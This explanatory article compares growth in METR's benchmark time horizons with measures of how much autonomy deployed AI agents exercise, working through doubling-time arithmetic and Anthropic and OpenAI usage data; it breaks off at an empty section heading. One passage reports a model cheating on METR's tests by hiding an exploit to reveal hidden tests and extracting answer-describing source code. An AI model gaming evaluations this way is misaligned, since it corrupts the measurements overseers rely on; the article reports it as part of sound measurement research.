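# Whether the autonomy of deployed AI agents grows as fast as benchmark time horizons

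## What the two curves measure and how their growth can be compared

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files, calling other programs or sending messages. This definition comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents that run on the company's Claude models. An agent consists of a language model inside a program, called the harness, that carries out the model's choices and returns the results. The model picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action, until it finishes or stops to ask something. Each action is a tool call, and a turn is the work between one human message and the agent's next stop. For example, if someone asks an agent to repair a failing test, and it opens four files, changes two of them, runs the test twice and then reports back, that is one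 turn with eight tool calls.

The usual measure of what AI agents can do alone is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability (50% unless a writer gives another figure). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Exercised autonomy is how much an agent in real use does without human direction, as opposed to what it could do, and the evidence on it comes from the logs of companies that sell agents. Forecasts of automation tend to rely on the time horizon, but the effect on an office or a codebase depends on how much work people actually hand over.

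Anthropic uses "autonomy" to mean, loosely, the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. In its view, autonomy depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed, so the same model can work almost unattended for one customer and ask another for permission before every edit. Anthropic calls the autonomy that models could handle but do not exercise in practice "deployment overhang". If the time horizon doubles faster than the autonomy agents exercise, the overhang widens.

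### Human task time and clock time

METR's time horizon for a model is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is the time the task takes skilled people whom METR pays to do it. A five-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for five hours, as METR explains in the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking fewer things up. METR does not publish their running times because these vary so much with the provider and the setup. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with 50% success.

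The horizon also does not measure how long someone could safely leave an agent alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, makes this point, noting that human completion time stands for the complexity of a task and that a 50% success rate is lower than many deployments require.

Clock time also depends on things other than the size of the task. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which shortens a turn. Subagents, which work on parts of a job at the same time, shorten it too. Failures can lengthen it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations, and describes a 22-minute run in which an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent its last 81 steps reporting that it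 was still waiting for a reply.

How long an agent runs also depends partly on how long the user asks it to run. The benchmark *AgentTime* (2026) adds one instruction to a task, telling the agent how long to work, from about a minute to several days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed the requested time by a typical factor of 1.2, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 missed it by a typical factor of 2.9. A longer turn may therefore reflect a harder task, a slower model, a stuck agent or a user who asked for a long run.

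### Four signals from real use

The count of consecutive tool calls is the length of the longest chain of actions in a transcript without human input. Anthropic has measured these chains, and counted how many times the person wrote something, in its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. This requires the whole session, which Anthropic has for Claude Code. On its public API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, requests arrive one by one and the company has no reliable way to join them into sessions. A long chain is also weak evidence by itself, for the reason Wang and colleagues give. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) add that some tool calls serve simple conversations, while some agentic work involves few of them.

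The directive share is the percentage of conversations in which the user hands over a task and the model completes it with minimal back-and-forth. It comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude, for which a Claude model sorts a sample of conversations into five modes. Directive use and feedback loops (the user automates a task and gives feedback as needed) count as automation. Learning, task iteration and validation count as augmentation, or collaborative use. Only a company that holds the conversations can sort them, and the results depend somewhat on which model does the sorting. Anthropic (2026) used a newer model for the Index report *Economic primitives* than for the previous report, and considers such effects modest. The same report distinguishes automation from autonomy. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly directive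 but leaves the model very little to decide.

Turn duration is the clock time from when an agent starts work to when it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted. The product's developer can see this directly, and its customers can see it too. For example, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's study, calculated turns from Claude Code telemetry. Definitions differ between companies. Johnston and colleagues add up all the time a user's agents are active in a day, including pauses of up to 30 minutes but not longer ones. They count overlapping turns separately, so one person's daily total can exceed 24 hours. This is a fair measure of how much agent work someone starts, but it has no counterpart in METR's scheme, which treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

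Task size is the estimated time an experienced human would need for the task a user delegates. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate those times from the prompts of a small sample of individual Codex users, who had agreed to the use of their data for training. They report the share of users who sent at least one request above a given size; OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* lists thresholds of 30 minutes and one, four and eight hours. Task size is the only one of the four signals measured in METR's unit, human working time. Unlike the horizon, it counts a request whether or not the agent completes it. The hours may also not be comparable, because METR's people start a task without prior context, like a new hire, and take longer than a professional who knows the project.

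### Doubling times and slopes

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double if it grows at a constant rate. After a time t such a quantity has grown by a factor of 2 to the power t/T, where T is the doubling time. Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = t × ln 2 / ln(end value / start value)

Suppose some measure of agent use rises from 20 minutes to 50 minutes in five months. The ratio is 2.5, its natural logarithm is 0.916, and ln 2 is 0.693, so the doubling time is T = 5 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 3.8 months. If the last reading were 45 minutes instead, T would be about 4.3 months. If the measure does not change, the formula divides by zero and there is no doubling time. If it falls, T is negative and its absolute value is the halving time.

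Any two readings give a value of T, whatever happened between them, and over a few months noise can change that value a good deal. This applies to the benchmark too. METR's error bars for a single model have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, and in its January note METR puts more trust in the slope of the long-run trend than in any one model's value.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Its slope is 1/T, the number of doublings per month. A deployment signal and the time horizon run parallel if their slopes over the same months are equal. If exercised autonomy starts out below capability, as Anthropic's overhang claim implies, the two converge when the signal's slope is steeper and diverge when the horizon's is. Parallel lines keep a constant ratio, while the gap in hours grows.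 For example, if a horizon goes from two hours to eight while typical delegated tasks go from 15 minutes to an hour, both have doubled twice, and the difference between them has grown from 1.75 hours to seven.

That example has human time on both sides. For turn duration it takes a conversion factor, the number of minutes of human work that an agent gets through in one minute of clock time. Human time equals clock time multiplied by that factor, and since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the slopes add:

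1/T(human time) = 1/T(clock time) + 1/T(factor)

If the factor stays constant, its slope is zero and drops out. The two curves can then share one plot, and their slopes can be compared without knowing how large the factor is, even though they measure different kinds of time. If the factor changes over time, the comparison fails. For example, if the longest turns last 30 minutes both this year and next, while agents go from four times human speed to eight, the clock-time curve is flat, but the work in a turn doubles from two human hours to four. Tool calls have the same problem, with human minutes per call as the factor. That factor could change in either direction, because a better model may need fewer calls for the same job.

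There is little reason to expect the factor to be constant. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic divided the estimated time for a human alone by the time for a human with AI, and got a speedup of about nine for prompts at high-school level and twelve at college level. A shift towards harder tasks would therefore change such a ratio even if the model stayed the same. In a February analysis of its own staff's transcripts, METR (2026) computed a similar ratio, but counted time with AI only in ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. This measures human attention, which can shrink while an agent's running time grows. Neither ratio is quite the factor needed for turn duration, but both show how much the result depends on which time is used as the denominator.

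The two curves are hard to compare even in a common unit. Anthropic also plotted success rates in real use against human task time to get what it calls an effective task horizon, but it raises the serious caveat that METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, whereas users choose their own. Users may not bring tasks they expect the model to fail. When a better model arrives, they may bring harder versions of the same job, so the success rate at a given task length could stay level even though the model has improved.

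### Shares and odds

A share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep a constant doubling time. A directive share of 30%, for example, can double only once, to 60%. While a share is small, its growth looks much like exponential growth, because it is on the early part of an S-shaped curve. Its growth rate has to fall later, so a comparison with the time horizon will show a divergence caused only by the 100% limit.

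A share cannot exceed 100%, but its odds, the share divided by one minus the share, have no upper limit. A share of 20% has odds of 0.25, 50% has odds of 1, and 80% has odds of 4. Suppose directive use went from 20% to 50% in one year and to 80% in the next. The share grew by a factor of 2.5 and then of 1.6, which looks like a slowdown, but the odds quadrupled both times, a steady doubling time of six months. When a habit spreads through a population along the standard S-curve (the logistic curve), its odds keep the same doubling time for as long as the spread goes on.

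Using odds only partly solves the problem. It works if the share of directive conversations is heading for 100%, but many conversations are questions that nobody would want to delegate. If the true ceiling is 60%, the odds flatten too. Doubling the odds of directive use also does not correspond to a fixed increase in task length, so the slope test gives at most a rough indication.

When growth is measured by the share of users above a threshold, the rate also depends on the threshold. In the data of Johnston and colleagues, the share of users with a request that would take a human at least one hour about doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, while the share with a request of at least eight hours grew about twelvefold. The odds grew by factors of roughly 4 and 16, which are closer together but still far from equal.

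### Averages, medians and tails

Different statistics of the same data can also grow at different rates. The median is the middle value, and the 99.9th percentile is the value that only one case in a thousand exceeds. In an invented example, 900 of January's 1,000 turns last one minute, 90 last ten minutes and 10 last an hour. July is the same except that the ten longest turns last four hours. The last column adds 1,000 one-minute turns from new users.

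| Turn duration | January | July | July, with newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Average | 2.4 min | 4.2 min | 2.6 min |
| 99.9th percentile | 60 min | 240 min | 240 min |

Without the newcomers, the 99.9th percentile doubles in three months and the average in more than seven, while the median has no doubling time. With them, the average's doubling time is over four years, although none of the existing users did anything differently. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused only by a change in the mix of users or tasks. It matters a great deal for products whose user numbers double within months.

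Both patterns appear in real data. In Claude Code, the median turn duration hardly changed while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, and Anthropic thinks a stream of inexperienced users helps explain why the median stayed flat. Among OpenAI's own staff, the lower percentiles of daily Codex runtime grew proportionally faster than the top. So a developer's choice to publish only the tail or only the median can determine whether autonomy appears to grow as fast as the benchmark.

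The 50% in METR's measure does not help in choosing which percentile of Anthropic's turn durations to use. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, set the two curves side by side and noted that METR's uses human-equivalent hours at a 50% success rate, while Anthropic's uses clock time at the 99.9th percentile. Using the median turn instead would not match METR's 50%, which is a model's chance of success on a fixed set of test tasks, because the median turn is the middle duration among whatever users happened to ask for that week.

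## The benchmark curve, March 2025 to 2026: from a seven-month doubling to about four

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 because it saw that AI agents struggled more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, which made longer tasks harder for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement, described agents whose abilities were rising very quickly but who still could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. At the time, the horizon was doubling about every seven months. By mid-2026, most estimates of the doubling time were closer to four months, and the strongest models had become too capable for the benchmark's tasks to measure well.

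### How METR computes a time horizon

The procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, starts with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97, nearly all from a METR collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a script that does it. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. A program can score every task.

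METR then paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human time. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR leaves out the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In the January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of the paper's main authors concedes that treating a failed attempt as a sign that the task takes longer would raise the lengths.

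Next come the agents. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR turns every result into a pass or a fail, with the threshold at human performance. It then fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1) to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which at 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 would succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes. Many tasks belong to families of similar ones,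 and METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time was 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The data run from GPT-2, at two seconds in 2019, to OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes in April 2025, an increase of about 3,300 times, or 11.7 doublings in a little over six years. The endpoints alone give 6.3 months per doubling, slightly less than the fitted value because o3 lies above the line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper's first version, ended with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes.

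METR already suspected that the trend was accelerating. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, but METR had low confidence in this faster trend because there were so few of them.

### Two revisions in early 2026

In January, METR (2026) replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing advanced AI). It found that this move made little difference, but the new tasks changed the curve's slope.

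| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The full series barely moved, partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but joined its old estimates for them to the new ones. The line from 2023 on became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different trend. The change of tasks therefore shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, which is a lot for a number that people use to predict when AI will complete month-long projects.

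The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR has human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and uses estimates for the rest. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

In March METR found an error in its own fit, a penalty on steep slopes that made every model's curve too shallow (METR 2026). A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so a curve that is too flat crosses the 50% line too far to the right. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of one doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at a four-month pace. The correction seems to have changed the growth rate little. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts 26 models up to April 2026 from METR's results file and reports doubling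 times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 since 2023.

### Horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives METR's 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals, for models at or near the frontier. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate the March correction, so the later ones among them are somewhat too high. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the original suite, so its value is not strictly comparable with the others.

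| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min to 2 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
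| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 h | above the reliable range |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the time horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 in six months, a doubling time of 3.3 months. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew by a factor of 3.4 in another six months, a doubling time of 3.4 months. The close agreement is partly luck, because the estimates are uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at 60 minutes and Opus 4.6 moves to either end of its interval, the doubling time across the whole year ranges from two to five months. This range slightly overstates the uncertainty, because a task suite that is too easy or too hard shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction.

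Most outside estimates of the doubling time are near four months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), gave "roughly every four months". Both are close to the 131 days that METR measured for models since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes the four-month figure to the original plot, which gave seven months.

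Errors in the estimated task lengths are a reason to prefer a doubling time of four months to three. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are more likely to be overestimates, and they have the most effect on the results for the strongest models. One correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and hardly changes the results for models before Opus 4.5. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet then becomes 4.1 months. METR warns against relying on the corrected value because the method extrapolates beyond the data.

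Another problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty barely rises between about two and 30 minutes. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the new suite, so any trend that starts in 2023 includes this easy stretch, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. The horizons in the table all lie beyond it, so they are better suited to comparison with usage data from the same months.

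### The 80% horizon

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In the 2025 paper it was a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon and grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days. That ratio implies an 80% horizon of 10 to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. On these figures, the 80% horizon doubled every four to five and a half months over the year, more slowly than the 50% horizon. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's 80% chart, and with that single model as the endpoint, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about three months.

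The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve treats such failures as extremely unlikely, so it flattens to accommodate them. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, which could only improve its results. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio fell from ten to about four, so it is unclear whether reliability lagged behind in early 2026.

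The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement either, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. As the January note explains, better results on very hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is probably more relevant for comparisons with deployment, but its exact level is at least as uncertain.

### Why the curve became hard to read in 2026

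Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The estimate then depends on a handful of long tasks and on the slope fitted to the shorter ones. METR's suite contains no task over 30 hours, and the lengths of its longest tasks are mostly guesses.

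METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, weeks after introducing it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted on 14 January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

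In June cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with those runs:

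| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | not meaningful on this suite |

Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art. The original measure therefore gives no reliable growth rate to compare with usage for the second half of 2026.

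On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the new plot includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. METR researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful, and models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that a single "task length" curve will represent the strongest models less and less well.

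Other indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, can fill part of the gap. The research institute Epoch AI computes this index from many benchmarks, and Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on it correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between index scores and time horizons in weaker models still holds beyond the range METR could test.

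The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a METR finding that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That points to continued or faster growth in capability at one company, but outsiders have limited means of checking it. METR disclosed in the original report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

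### Objections and METR's replies

Critics often point to the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 fell. It adds that because the topics are public, a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. One of the METR paper's authors answered a similar complaint under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who had written tasks for the suite. He said that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, and that errors in individual tasks hardly affect the trend since 2019 because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

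That reply works for the long-run slope. It is weaker for the single year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, where a few tasks can change the result a great deal, and METR's own check partly supports the critics. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects this sensitivity to a few tasks. Also applying the noise correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes and raises the doubling time to five months.

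A separate dispute concerns what the human times represent. METR compared its contractors with the maintainers of its own code and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. Agents' success rates matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell below those based on the maintainers' times. An "eight-hour task" on METR's scale might therefore take an employee who knows the project an hour or less. Human effort also does not predict success everywhere. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance software work, did not correlate with a model's success rate, and the January note does not explain why.

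Naam calculates, from figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work, that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's contractor comparison could explain a factor of 5 to 18, which leaves a factor of about two to eight. Messier tasks may account for part of the remaining gap, since METR found that models do worse when goals are unclear or conditions change. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, and in the 2025 paper performance on messier and cleaner tasks improved at similar rates. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on the METR trend, which would mean the gap was growing.

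Much of the argument is about what people infer from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely it circulates, often with the implication that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference on several grounds. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model has an even chance at each two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

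A doubled time horizon does not imply twice as much automation. An agent might need half as many interventions but fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes a person longer. Some work is worth delegating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. Agents also score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

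METR found that time horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Trends were similar across fields, so the software curve is a reasonable guide to how fast horizons grow elsewhere but a poor guide to how long they are. According to the January note, none of METR's tasks at the time involved repeated exchanges with a human. This matters for any comparison with real use, where a user may correct an agent halfway through, answer its question or change the assignment.

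## February to August 2025: consecutive tool calls at Anthropic double

Anthropic's employees began using Claude Code early. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, December 2025) analyses 200,000 of their transcripts from February and August 2025.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of consecutive tool calls | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Messages from the person ("human turns") | 6.2 | 4.1 |
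| Rated task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The 21.2 in the first row is the average of each session's longest chain of tool calls. Most chains are shorter than the longest in their session, so Anthropic's summary that Claude Code generally handles around 20 actions before it needs a person can be misleading.

On the complexity scale, 1 means basic edits and 5 means expert work that would take a human weeks or months. Fixing Python import errors is typical of tasks averaging 3.2, and building and tuning a caching system is typical of those averaging 3.8. The rise of 0.6 can't be converted into a doubling time because points on the scale don't correspond to fixed numbers of hours. The rise does suggest that the chains of tool calls got longer partly because people handed over harder work.

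Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. Some seem to have taken the phrase to mean no checking at all, and others light oversight. Respondents tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, dull or low-stakes, and kept high-level design for themselves. So a chain of 21 tool calls often ended with an engineer reading the result closely.

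The survey probably overrepresents enthusiasts. About half the answers came from posts in Slack channels, the answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. These biases are more likely to have raised the delegated share than lowered it. Anthropic asked the question only once, so the survey can't show how fast the share grew.

### The comparison with the time horizon

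The longest chains grew by a factor of 2.16 in six months. The doubling time is

T = 6 × ln 2 / ln(21.2 / 9.8) = 6 × 0.693 / 0.772 ≈ 5.4 months

Whether that growth is fast or slow depends on which benchmark figure it is compared with. The table shows what 9.8 calls would have grown to in six months at each of five rates.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Factor over six months | 9.8 calls become |
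|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 (60 to 101 minutes) | 8.0 months | 1.7 | 16.5 |
| METR's original trend since 2019 | 7 months | 1.8 | 17.8 |
| **Tool calls at Anthropic** | **5.4 months** | **2.2** | **21.2** |
| METR's revised trend since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (60 to 214 minutes) | 3.3 months | 3.6 | 35.0 |
| METR's revised trend since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 40.6 |

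When Anthropic published the study, the usual reference for capability growth was the seven-month doubling time from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and exercised autonomy appeared to be growing faster than capability. Two months later, someone comparing the same transcripts with METR's new 89-day doubling time would have concluded that capability was doubling nearly twice as fast as autonomy.

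The Claude row is the fairest comparison for these users, because they worked with Claude, not GPT-5. By that measure tool calls grew faster than the horizon, but the margin is within the benchmark's error. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at 60 minutes and Opus 4 moves to either end of its 95% interval, the Claude horizon either did not grow or doubled every four months, and the 5.4-month doubling time for tool calls lies between the two. The choice of task suite matters less here. METR first put Opus 4 at 80 minutes, on the original suite, as tdko noted on the forum LessWrong (*tdko's Shortform*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 minutes on that suite, which makes the horizon's doubling time just under nine months.

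It is also unclear which models to compare. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were Anthropic's most capable models in August, but the study does not name the models behind the February transcripts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out only in February, so an older and weaker model may have done part of that month's work. In that case, the capability available to staff grew by more than the table shows. Anthropic's engineers also get early access to new tools, which could affect the comparison at either end. On this evidence, the two curves rose at roughly similar rates, but a more precise comparison would need better data on both.

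### What two months of transcripts can support

Two measurements are too few to show whether growth is exponential or linear. The increase from 9.8 to 21.2 calls fits exponential growth, which would give about 46 calls by February 2026, and a steady gain of 11.4 calls every six months, which would give about 33, equally well. An unusual average in either month would also distort the estimated doubling time. If the August average had been 18, the doubling time would have been 6.8 months, and at 25 it would have been 4.4.

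Part of the growth could have come from people interrupting less, without the agent doing more. The number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and fewer messages split the same tool calls into longer chains. If the longest chain in a session is always the same multiple of the average chain, this drop alone would lengthen it by a factor of 1.5. Tool calls per session would then have grown by a factor of only 1.4, which accounts for the rest of the 2.16-fold growth in the longest chain. Fewer interruptions are still a real gain in autonomy, but the amount of work in a session probably grew much more slowly than the longest chain.

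The mix of tasks also changed. Implementing new features rose from 14.3% of usage to 36.9%, and code design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. New features plausibly take longer chains of calls than small fixes, which would raise the average even if nothing changed within each kind of task. If feature work took three times as many consecutive calls as other work, the new mix would have raised the average from 9.8 to about 13, roughly a third of the observed increase. For the shift toward feature work to explain the whole increase, chains on features would have to average 53 calls in both months and chains on everything else fewer than three, which is hard to believe.

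It is debatable whether that third should count as growth in autonomy. If the same engineers moved from asking for fixes to asking for whole features, they delegated more, and exercised autonomy did grow. If new teams arrived with different work, the change is a composition effect. Anthropic mentions both possible explanations, that Claude had become better at complex tasks and that teams had adopted Claude Code for different workflows, but its data cannot separate them.

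Anthropic also sampled transcripts proportionally across the two periods, so the figures describe the mix of usage, not its volume. The share of usage that went to building features more than doubled, but the study cannot show whether staff built more features in total. It gives only averages, which a few very long sessions can raise, as in the earlier turn-duration example.

Anthropic's staff are also unusual users because they work for the company that makes the agent, and they work in software, where tests can catch many mistakes. Anthropic doubts that the findings currently generalise to other organisations.

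### Production agents in 2025

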